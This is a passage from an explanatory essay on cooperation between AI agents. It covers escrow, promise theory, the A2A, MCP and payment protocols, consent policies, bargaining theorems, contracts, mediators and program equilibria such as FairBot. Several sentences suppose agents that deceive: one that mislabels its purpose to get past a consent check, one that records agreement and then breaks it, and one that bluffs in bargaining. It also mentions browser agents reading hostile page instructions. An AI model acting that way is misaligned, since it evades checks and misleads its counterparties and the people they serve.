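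Zoe's protection has two weaknesses. The first is that a contract may stop abruptly before it pays refunds. Agoric designed Zoe to pay everyone out in that case, but its *How Zoe Ensures You Won't Leave Empty Handed* acknowledged that Agoric's test network did not yet have this feature. The second is that Zoe depends on the issuers of the assets. Agoric's *Limited Risk from Bad Issuers* describes only partial protection for an offer that includes assets from a badly behaved issuer, and counting tokens does not establish whether they are worth anything.

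### Promises about conduct

Escrow works for things a program can hold, but much of what agents want from one another is conduct, such as delivering on Tuesday or keeping an address private. *Promise theory* describes such arrangements. It dates from 2004 and grew out of CFEngine, a program that manages data centres through many small agents that each manage themselves. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies it to people, machines and language models.

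The theory's basic rule is that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. The seller's agent can promise to have the bicycle ready, but not that the courier will arrive. It can promise delivery on condition that the courier turns up, but Burgess counts this as a promise only if the courier has promised to come and the seller's agent has told the buyer that it is relying on the courier's promise. He attributes many failures in systems of agents to attempts to get around the basic rule.

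An offer has no effect until the other side accepts it. Burgess writes an offer as +*b* and an acceptance as −*b*, and treats the acceptance as a second promise, which the receiver makes. If the two don't match exactly, only the overlap takes effect:

*b*(effective) = *b*(offered) ∩ *b*(accepted)

If the courier offers delivery from Monday to Wednesday and the buyer accepts Tuesday to Thursday, they have an arrangement for Tuesday and Wednesday. Burgess contrasts this with an *imposition*, an attempt to make someone accept something without arranging it first, like throwing a ball to a person who isn't looking. He considers impositions mostly ineffective because the receiver may not notice them and has no particular reason to comply.

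The receiver always makes the final decision, which Burgess calls the Downstream Principle. He concludes that a customer whose supplier breaks a promise should have arranged a second supplier, and that a person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot shouldn't blame the chatbot. This is sensible advice for someone running a data centre, who can keep a spare server, but it is much less convincing for a buyer who wants one particular bicycle. Burgess accepts that an agent with no alternative has given up its independence, and he leaves blame to social norms and the law. The theory is more useful for checking whether each agent in a plan has promised its own part and whether each recipient has accepted.

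A promise in this sense is only an intention an agent has made known, so it is weaker than a credible commitment. Burgess thinks guarantees are impossible between independent agents. Escrow comes closer to a guarantee, but only for assets the owner has already handed over.

### The protocols in use in 2026

The agents that companies deploy today mostly rely on simpler mechanisms. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version came out in March 2026. More than 150 organisations supported A2A by its first anniversary, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation since December 2025 (Goujon, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*,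 2026).

Under A2A, an agent publishes an *agent card* that describes what it can do, how to reach it and how callers must identify themselves. In Burgess's terms, the card is an offer. Another agent reads it and decides whether to hand over a task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the stable version added signed cards, which make it harder to forge someone else's card. By design, the protocol does not cover what the agent doing the task does internally, so a buyer's agent that asks a courier's agent for a route can't tell which tools or other services see the address.

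MCP controls an agent's access to tools with OAuth, the same system that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. The agent gets a token with *scopes*, fixed permissions such as "read the calendar". Since November 2025 an agent has been able to ask for scopes as it needs them, so a user can allow reading at the start and refuse when the agent later asks to edit. Karp counts OAuth tokens as a kind of capability, since whoever holds one can use it, and the holder can exchange it for a weaker one. MCP therefore already supports a rough version of the lending example, but the service decides which scopes exist, so if a calendar offers only "read" and "edit", nobody can lend the right to ask about one afternoon.

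Payments need a further step, because a seller has to know that an agent's principal authorised a purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses A2A's optional extensions to let an agent advertise that it can handle payments. The principal signs a *mandate* that states what the agent may buy, and the seller or the payment company can check a purchase against it.

Mandates can be narrow or broad. IETF's *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a working draft and not a standard, starts from a receipt that approves one exact action and works only once. It proposes adding a broader form of authority for agents that need to act repeatedly within limits. For example, a bicycle buyer could sign a mandate for one specific bicycle at 50, or for any bicycle up to 60 before Friday. The narrow mandate lets him refuse each deal, but he has to be available to sign. If he signs the broad one, his agent can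 buy while he sleeps, but a signature check won't catch a bad choice below 60.

| | Who can refuse, and when | What remains unguaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | The caller, after reading the card. The called agent, if the caller fails to identify itself | How the called agent does the task and what it does with the data |
| MCP | The user, when the agent asks for a scope. The tool's server, if a request goes beyond the scopes | What the agent does with data it was allowed to read |
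| Signed mandate | The principal, before signing. The seller or payment company, if a purchase goes beyond the mandate | Whether the purchase was wise and whether the goods arrive |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews research up to the end of August 2026 and concludes that A2A and MCP help systems work together but do not make delegation trustworthy. It also points out that a specification defines messages but does not show that any software follows it.

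These protocols also matter only when agents use them, and many agents can now bypass them by operating a browser with a mouse and keyboard. Such an agent acts through its user's open accounts, so it is in much the same position as Alisha's solitaire game, and it may also read hostile instructions on a page. Zhu and Cai consider structured requests much easier to check, because the service can verify the caller, test the request against a fixed format and keep a record.

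### Making the caller accept the terms

Anumati is Kadaboina's attempt to fill one of these gaps, the lack of a standard way to agree on how a caller may use a service. It is an extension to A2A and MCP that leaves both unchanged.

A service's agent card marks the extension as required and links to a policy. The calling agent downloads the policy and computes its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. If the hash matches the published one, the agent reviews the policy and returns a consent record with an entry for every clause. The service does not start work until it has a complete record for the current version.

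The agent can accept the policy, reject it or accept it with objections. An objection blocks only the services that the disputed clause governs, so an agent that objects to a rule about sharing customer data might still get a summary of public statistics. The agent can explain its objection, but Kadaboina describes no step in which the service replies with different terms. This gives the agent more choice than a person gets from a tick-box for accepting terms, but it isn't negotiation.

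Before each action, the agent also sends the service a record of its reasoning. The service can file these records, or it can require the agent to wait for permission each time, which is slower but lets the service veto the action. Each record points back to an earlier one, so an investigator can reconstruct what the agent had agreed to at any moment. If both sides rewrote the history together, their signatures would not reveal it, so Kadaboina suggests storing fingerprints of the records with an outside party.

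He tested the design with a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified system. It found no violations of nine rules, such as the rule that no service runs without consent, in a model with up to three policy updates, two changes to the calling agent and four action records for each consent. He also found that checking a single consent record took about 0.02 milliseconds, compared with 20 to 100 milliseconds for a typical internet request. That figure excludes the time for the extra messages and for checking signatures, which his code does not yet do.

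These results show that the design is consistent and adds little overhead, but not that agents would follow the terms. In the demonstration with two Gemini agents, the check that blocked the profiling request relied on the purpose the caller stated. An agent that called its profiling "statistical analysis" would presumably have got through.

Kadaboina acknowledges that a dishonest agent can record that it understood a ban and then break it, but he argues that the false record would at least be evidence of bad faith. That evidence is useful if a court or an employer later reads the record. He expects the first users to be companies whose departments run both agents, where such lies are least likely and consent between strangers matters least.

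### Whether the agent understood the deal

Kadaboina lists understanding as "verified" under Anumati, but even an honest agent can be wrong when it reports that it understood. In his demonstration, a language model read the clauses, and he warns that two runs on the same policy could produce different answers. For real use, he recommends something more predictable, such as a program with fixed rules. Such a program would give consistent answers, but it reads a coded version of the policy that somebody has derived from the ordinary text, and it would repeat any error in that coding every time.

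A misunderstanding can also pass every other check. Suppose the buyer is very tall and the listing gives a child's frame size. His agent overlooks this and offers up to 60 for the title. The mandate covers the purchase, the title is genuine, and the escrow program completes the exchange at 50. Everyone receives what they asked for, but the bicycle is too small for the buyer to ride.

More precise language would not necessarily help. Burgess describes a trade-off in the size of a vocabulary. A small one can give each word an exact meaning, but the two sides have to agree on the meanings beforehand, and there is much that they can't express. A large one lets agents explain themselves, but they have to talk more and may still not mean the same thing. An offer of 60 for a particular title is precise because it leaves out everything about the bicycle. Miller and Stiegler expected programs to be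 unable to capture the subtleties of ordinary contracts, and proposed *split contracts*, with code for the parts a program can enforce and prose for the rest, which somebody has to interpret when the parties disagree.

Zhu and Cai suggest testing the outcome instead of the agent's account of it. They would use evidence from outside the model to compare what happened with what the principal wanted. For the bicycle, a separate program could compare the frame size with the buyer's height before the money leaves escrow. A second AI agent could check conditions that are harder to code, although Zhu and Cai warn that groups of agents can fail together. Either check could save this buyer his 50, but only if someone had included the frame size in it.

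## The view that the rules must make cooperation pay

Software can make sure that agents are free to refuse a deal, but they can still miss one that both would want. Game theorists who study *multiagent systems*, in which programs with different owners interact, think the rules must also make an agent gain by taking part, being honest and keeping its word, so that nobody has to rely on the other side's agent being decent.

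Tewolde and colleagues apply this view to language models. Developers can encourage cooperation through instructions or extra training, but that depends on every user and company choosing to do so. Competition also discourages cooperation, since programs that learn by playing one-off social dilemmas tend to end up defecting. Tewolde and colleagues therefore want an approach that is "morality-agnostic" and works "even among fully optimized rational agents" that care only about themselves. Under this approach, agents must remain able to act as they could have without the rules, and the rules can't bring in rewards from outside.

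### Rules for bargaining

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin took this approach to negotiation between computers in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994). They could not assume that the machines would share a goal, because different people would design them. *Fetch.ai* (Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical problem from this research. Two agents each have a list of tasks, and some tasks are on both lists. One agent could do the duplicates for both, but each would prefer the other to do them. Researchers looked for protocols that would divide the work fairly even if one agent had more memory or a faster processor.

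Rosenschein and Zlotkin's best-known protocol is the *monotonic concession protocol*. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. If either agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, they have an agreement. Otherwise, each agent must either repeat its proposal or make one that is better for the other agent. If neither concedes, the talks end without a deal. The talks must end eventually if the number of possible deals is finite.

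The protocol doesn't specify which agent should concede. An agent that never concedes will get almost everything from one that always does. Rosenschein and Zlotkin recommended the *Zeuthen strategy*, in which the agent with more to lose from a breakdown concedes. According to *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006), they named both the protocol and the strategy, but the basic ideas date from the 1950s.

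Suppose both agents in the bicycle sale know that the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 60. The seller's agent opens at 58 and the buyer's at 44. The seller would gain 18 at her own price and 4 at the buyer's, so giving in would cost her 14 of her 18, or 78%. The buyer would gain 16 at his own price and 2 at the seller's, so giving in would cost him 14 of his 16, or 88%. The seller has less reason to risk a breakdown, so her agent concedes. It goes down to 55, just enough that the buyer's agent should concede next. The buyer's agent goes up to 46, and after a few more moves they meet at 50.

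This works because each agent knows the other's limit. If the seller's agent could convince the buyer's agent that the seller's minimum was 50, the same strategy would lead to a price of 55, and the seller would gain 15 instead of 10. The buyer's agent has the same reason to bluff, and if both do, they may lose the sale.

### Why some good deals must fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no clever protocol can completely solve this problem. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one object that they can't divide. Each side knows what the object is worth to it but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile. Both sides want the highest expected gain and do not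 otherwise mind risk. Under these conditions, no bargaining rules can have all of these properties:

- Neither side gains by lying about its value if the other is honest.
- Each side, knowing its own value, expects at least to break even by taking part.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never when the seller values it more.
- Nobody outside the deal pays a subsidy.

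The second property, the participation constraint, requires that an agent expect to at least break even when it knows its own value but not the other side's. The agent may still lose on a particular deal. Agoric's offer safety is stricter because it protects each trader from a loss in every outcome, provided the trader has stated its true limit.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also describe earlier work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, who found rules with the other three properties. Under those rules, some traders may expect to lose by taking part. A platform could therefore make every worthwhile sale happen if it could force people to trade, but it has to give up some of those sales if people can refuse.

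Real bargaining is full of bluffing, but a proof that assumes the first property, honest reporting, still covers it because of a result called the *revelation principle*. Take any bargaining game in which both agents play their best strategies, bluffs included. Now imagine a coordinator to whom each agent privately reports its value, and who then plays those same strategies on the agents' behalf. If an agent could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game. Since both agents were already playing their best strategies, neither can gain by lying, and honest reports lead to the same results as the original bluffing.

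An agent will be honest only if honesty earns it at least as much as any lie would, and the money for that has to come out of the gains from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that if the seller's cost and the buyer's value can each be anything from 0 to 1, with every number equally likely, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's cost by at least 1/2 on average across the sales that take place. The average gap would be only 1/3 if every worthwhile sale took place, so some of those sales must be lost.

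The solution is to give up the sales with the smallest gaps. If sales happen only when the gap is at least *d*, the average gap is *d* + (1 − *d*)/3, which reaches 1/2 when *d* = 1/4. The best voluntary rule therefore allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. A gap of size *x* has probability density 1 − *x*, so the expected gains are:

Every worthwhile sale: ∫₀¹ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 1/6

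Best voluntary rule: ∫₁⸝₄¹ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 9/64

The best voluntary rule blocks 7 in 16 worthwhile sales but loses only about 16% of the possible gain, because the blocked sales are the least valuable. For every worthwhile sale to happen, an outsider would have to pay an expected subsidy of 1/6, which equals the entire expected gain from trade.

A simple game achieves this best result. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which, on a scale from 0 to 100, the seller asks for two-thirds of her cost plus 25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of his value plus about 8.3. The bicycle seller with a cost of 40 would ask for about 52, and the buyer with a value of 60 would offer about 48. They wouldn't trade, even though both would gain from trading at 50. If the buyer's value were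 70, he would offer 55, and they would trade at about 53.

A fixed price does nearly as well and is much simpler. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) considers a price of 1/2 that each side can only accept or reject. Neither side has any reason to lie, whatever it believes about the other. A broker who controls the only way to trade and seeks the most profit would be worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that this broker would block every sale in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 1/2.

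| Rule | When a sale happens | Expected gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale | Value exceeds cost | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best voluntary rule | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Cost is below 1/2 and value above it | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker seeking profit | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/2 | 1/12, half of it the broker's | 50% |

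For agents from different companies, the fixed price seems the better choice. The best voluntary rule depends on each agent having correct beliefs about the other's likely values, and agents that have just met may not have them. Someone still has to choose the price, but that takes less information. Kang and Vondrák prove that if both sides' values come from the same distribution, the best fixed price is the average value, which secures at least half of the possible gain whatever the distribution.

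The theorem matters less in some common situations. If both sides know that the buyer values the object more, they will always accept a price between their ranges of possible values. The theorem can also fail if only a few values are possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. As the number of buyers and sellers grows, the losses shrink towards zero. They matter most when two agents negotiate over something unusual. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) gives patent portfolio deals as an example involving several assets.

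This weakens the first view's promise of mutually beneficial trade, but not its claim that people shouldn't force deals on one another. A right to refuse protects each side from a loss, but any rules that preserve it will leave some gains unrealized.

### Contracts that make defection unprofitable

Even when two agents agree on a deal, one may break it. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, think promises by AI agents are especially weak, because people can start and stop agents at will, and an agent may not last long enough to have a reputation to lose. A *contract* is an agreed record of obligations or payments that depend on what the parties do, and it can change what an agent gains by defecting.

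In *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 3 and the agent that cooperated gets 0. Suppose the agents sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2, which leaves the defector with 1 and the cooperator with 2:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. Cooperating is now a *dominant* action, one that is better for an agent regardless of what the others do. The same is true for B, so both cooperate and neither has to make the payment. Any payment above 1 would have this effect. If the payment were exactly 1, an agent would do equally well by cooperating or defecting.

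Both agents should also be willing to sign, since they would defect and get 1 each without the contract but get 2 each with it. The contract also protects an agent that has misjudged the other, since a cooperator that meets a defector now gets 2 instead of 0.

Someone must still be able to tell who defected and collect the money. A deposit in escrow would take care of collection if the agents can afford one. The payment must also be worth something to the agent that receives it. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it may not be, for example when the loser is emotionally attached to an item that means little to anyone else.

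### Mediators that act for both sides

A *mediator* can produce the same cooperation without moving any money. It is a third party that acts, by a published rule, for those agents that choose to delegate to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule can be to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for the one that did if only one delegates. An agent that doesn't delegate still chooses for itself. These are A's payoffs:

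| | B delegates | B cooperates on its own | B defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A cooperates on its own | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A defects on its own | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A never does worse by delegating than by choosing for itself. If B also delegates, A gets 2 instead of 1 or 0. If B defects, the mediator defects for A, so A gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by cooperating. Delegating therefore always satisfies A's participation constraint, even if A has misjudged B.

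Escrow protects both sides in a similar way, but the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to mediate because the mediator has to control what the agents do. The agents may have to give it access to their accounts or equipment, and they have to trust it to follow its rule.

The incentive to delegate is weaker than the incentive to cooperate under the contract. If A expects B to defect without delegating, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so it has no reason to delegate. Two agents that each expect the other to defect could therefore leave a good mediator unused.

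A mediator also can't enable some deals that a contract can. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which one player can either take 1 for itself or give the other player 10 and get nothing. A mediator can choose between these actions, but it can't give the first player a reason to prefer the generous one. If a contract commits the other player to pay 5 in return, both get 5.

Game theorists developed most of these ideas before anyone tested them on language models. Tewolde and colleagues trace their mediators to Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) and to Kalai and colleagues (2010), who studied agents that commit conditionally. Haupt and colleagues (2024) brought formal contracts to *reinforcement learning*, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. According to Wyse and colleagues, researchers in that line of work fixed the form of the contract, and the agents bargained only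 over a number in it. Such contracts can rule out wasteful equilibria, but Tewolde and colleagues note that they can also divide the gains very unequally.

### What the four mechanisms can sustain

Tewolde and colleagues compare contracts and mediators with two older ways to support cooperation. Under *repetition*, the same agents keep meeting. Under *reputation*, agents change partners but can see what each new partner has done before.

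Theorem 1 in *CoopEval* covers all four. Take any game in which the agents each choose an action once, at the same time, and let *s*\* be one of its equilibria. Let *a* be a combination of actions that gives every agent more than *s*\* does:

*uᵢ*(*a*) > *uᵢ*(*s*\*) for every agent *i*

Each of the four mechanisms then has an equilibrium in which every agent gets exactly what *a* would give it. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *s*\* is mutual defection and *a* is mutual cooperation.

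The equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point, even after an unexpected move. The agents would therefore have reason to carry out every threat in the plan.

The proofs all use the same idea. The agents plan to play *a*, and if any of them departs from it, they all go back to *s*\*. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability *δ* that they play again. An agent that always cooperates expects 2/(1 − *δ*) in total. If it defects in the first round, it gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, so it expects 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good if *δ* is 1/2 or more. Two strangers who will never meet again have a *δ* of 0, so repetition can't help them.

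Reputation needs more information, because a defection in an agent's record may have been deserved. In the proof, every agent starts out in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner in good standing. Agents defect against any partner that has lost it. To apply this rule, an agent must know about its partner's earlier partners, their partners, and so on. For agents that see only what their partner did and what others did to it, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which some of the threats may not be credible.

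Some other common arrangements help no more than talk does. Each agent still does better by defecting if a third party only gives advice, or if A publicly commits to cooperate whatever happens. A's commitment helps only if it depends on what B does, as under the contract and the mediator.

The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. It is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect, and an agent that expects the others to do this has no reason to act differently. Someone also has to write a suitable contract or choose a suitable rule for the mediator, and Tewolde and colleagues consider this the critical task. When they tried the four mechanisms on language models, some mechanisms produced far more cooperation than others.

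### When offers of payment backfire

The contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma takes effect only if both agents accept it. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; published in a journal in 2005) studies what happens without that condition. In its model, all players simultaneously announce binding payments that they will make to others, depending on what everyone does, and then they play the game. Everyone knows all the payoffs, and making an offer costs nothing.

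Jackson and Wilkie found that letting players freely offer to pay one another can prevent an efficient outcome that they would otherwise have reached. Many economists, however, would expect such offers to lead to an efficient outcome. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely will find a way to pay one another for the harm or benefit they cause.

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with a version of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

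| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| First driver goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The drivers' highest combined payoff is 3, when the first swerves and the second goes straight. This is an equilibrium, since neither driver would gain by changing course alone. But suppose the first driver makes a binding promise to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. That outcome would then give the first driver −19, so going straight is better for the first driver whatever the second does. The second has to swerve to avoid a crash. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1, the second gets 0 instead of 2, and the first never has to pay the 20.

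The promise looks generous but works as a threat. The second driver never agreed to it and would have been better off without it. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, a player can cancel an offer by promising to pay the same amount back, but the players make all their offers at the same time, so a player has to anticipate which offer to cancel.

The same problem can prevent cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets −1. If each promises the other 2 for cooperating, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But given B's promise, A can do better by instead promising B slightly more than 1 for each player who cooperates. A would then have to pay B if A itself cooperated, so A defects, while B is paid just enough to cooperate. A ends up with almost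 3, and B with almost nothing.

Jackson and Wilkie derive a test from this. A player's *solo payoff* is the most it could secure if it alone could make offers. With two players, an outcome can survive only if it gives each of them at least their solo payoff. In this example both solo payoffs are 3, and no outcome gives both players that much. Cooperation can survive with other payoffs. In *CoopEval*'s smaller Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that alone could make offers would get at most 2, which mutual cooperation already gives it.

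One remedy is to let the other side refuse. Geffner and colleagues consider a rule under which players see all the offers and then vote, with a single objection cancelling every offer. Any outcome with the highest possible total payoff can then be an equilibrium, provided it makes everyone better off than some equilibrium of the original game. Geffner and colleagues consider this power unrealistic in most settings because it lets players void other people's binding contracts. It seems more practical for software agents, because a platform that enforces payments can require everyone's approval before an offer becomes binding.

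For other settings, one proposal is to make offers in small steps. In each round, players can promise only a limited amount, and the offers continue only if everyone agrees. Suppose that in a joint project the first player would gain 10 and the second would lose 3. If neither attempts it, both get 0, and if only one attempts it, both lose 2. With a single unrestricted offer, the first player has no reason to promise much more than 1. Once the second player expects the first to go ahead, it would lose 2 by staying out, so it may accept that promise, which reduces its loss on the project from 3 to about 2.

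With a limit of 1 per round, the first player can promise 1 in each of six rounds, which leaves it with 4 and the second player with 3. If either departs from this plan, both abandon the project. The limit matters because it keeps any single promise too small to make abandoning the project irrational. Geffner and colleagues compare this to disarmament talks in which each side gives up a few weapons at a time so that neither is exposed to attack.

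Consent works less well when more agents are involved. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen study players who can negotiate contracts about their behaviour. With two players, all the equilibria they consider plausible are efficient. With three or more, voluntary participation can make all of them inefficient, for example when an agent stays out of the negotiations and still benefits from what the others contribute.

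These remedies, like *CoopEval*'s theorem, also assume that the players know one another's payoffs. *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (2015) discusses Coase's case of a polluter and its victim. If the victim knows what stopping would cost the polluter, it can offer just enough to cover that, and the efficient outcome is an equilibrium. If only the polluter knows the cost, it has a reason to exaggerate it and the victim has a reason to offer too little, so some clean-ups that would benefit both will not happen.

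## Agents that inspect each other's code before agreeing

Contracts and mediators rely on a third party to collect payments or act for both sides. Software agents may not need one, because one program can read another's code before deciding what to do. A buyer can't inspect how a human seller will decide whether to keep her promise, but if she leaves that decision to a program that runs exactly as written, his agent can inspect the program's code.

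### Cooperating with an exact copy

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave this idea its standard form in 2004. Each player in a game submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other program and outputs an action. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player can gain by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same.

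For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz used a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The payoffs are again those in *CoopEval*. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both players submit this program, they each get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, even though they meet only once and no money changes hands. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee with earlier versions of the same program.

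Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If the players could produce a set of payoffs by choosing their strategies independently, some program equilibrium achieves those payoffs, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player must get at least 1. Visible code therefore allows mutual cooperation in equilibrium, but it also allows mutual defection and an outcome in which one player gets 1.2 and the other 2.4.

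The matching program is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* gives the example of a changed comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. Two programs that differ only in a comment behave identically towards everyone else but defect against each other and get 1 each. Agents written separately by two companies would never match. A list of approved programs would help only with programs someone had thought of in advance.

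### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues' program *FairBot* reads the other program and, instead of comparing texts, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with FairBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms can describe programs because any text can be coded as a number. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it never ends up with 0.

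It is much less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, but whether the other cooperates depends on what it can prove about the first, and so on. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of this question. After discussing it in small groups for about five minutes, around 95% predicted that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

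They cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose the axioms prove that a particular statement is true if it has a proof. Löb's theorem says that the axioms then prove the statement itself.

Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Anyone who reads FairBot's code can prove this implication. Löb's theorem then implies that the statement has a proof, so both FairBots find it and cooperate.

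This can look like getting something for nothing. Critch and colleagues outline why the theorem holds, and for two FairBots the argument goes like this:

1. Logicians know how to construct sentences that refer to themselves. Let *L* be the sentence "If *L* has a proof, both FairBots cooperate."
2. Suppose *L* has a proof. The axioms can then also prove that *L* has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Combining this fact with *L* gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
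3. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both find it and cooperate. So if *L* has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. But this is exactly what *L* states, so steps 2 and 3 have proved *L*.
4. Since *L* has a proof, it follows from *L* that both FairBots cooperate. This completes the proof that each of them was looking for.

The argument holds even when the two programs have different source code. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, as do some that use different axioms.

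The same reasoning can also lead two copies of a program to defect, even one seemingly more trusting than FairBot. Suppose the program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. A proof that both copies defect would make both of them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues conclude that before two human organisations open their records to each other, each should adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. The organisations could then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. It would not be a contract, because it would carry no penalties, but it could still make its prediction come true.

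Barasz and colleagues consider it a fault that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, scoring 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Their *PrudentBot* cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates. Proving the second condition requires slightly stronger axioms, because PrudentBot may have to show that another program's search for a proof will fail.

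Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting an unconditional cooperator by comparing it to a cold virus, which nobody thinks they should help spread in return for its not making them sicker. The comparison is much less convincing when the cooperator is an agent acting for a person, who ends up with 0. A principal who cares at all about the people on the other side might reasonably prefer FairBot. No program, including PrudentBot, is the best choice against every opponent, because somebody could always write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others.

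### Proofs short enough to find

Barasz and colleagues mostly studied programs that can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. A bounded FairBot checks every proof up to *k* characters long and defects if none shows that its opponent will cooperate with it. With a limit of 10 characters, it can't prove even simple facts about another program, but when *k* is large enough, two bounded FairBots cooperate.

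Checking every string of characters would still take far too long, because the number of strings grows exponentially with *k*. Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search doesn't affect the result. If both programs start with a proof that their designers already know, they can finish in a fraction of a second. A bounded FairBot defects against a program that would have cooperated but whose code is too tangled to analyse within the limit, so designers have a reason to write agents that others can easily understand.

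Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put the theory of these bounded programs into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also settled what happens when a bounded FairBot meets the more trusting program. FairBot searches for a proof that the trusting program cooperates, and the trusting program searches for a proof that FairBot defects. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns either proof into the other without changing its length, so both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, the trusting program would defect despite a proof that it cooperates, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and gets 3, while the trusting program cooperates and gets 0.

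PrudentBot is harder to adapt. Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded version, but whether it cooperates with a copy of itself depends on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that a search of a given length fails.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run the other program and copy its action, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, described in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability *e* and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action.

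When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run cooperates outright with probability *e*, so the chance that the chain continues beyond *n* runs is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the action of the one it simulated. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and each player gets 2.

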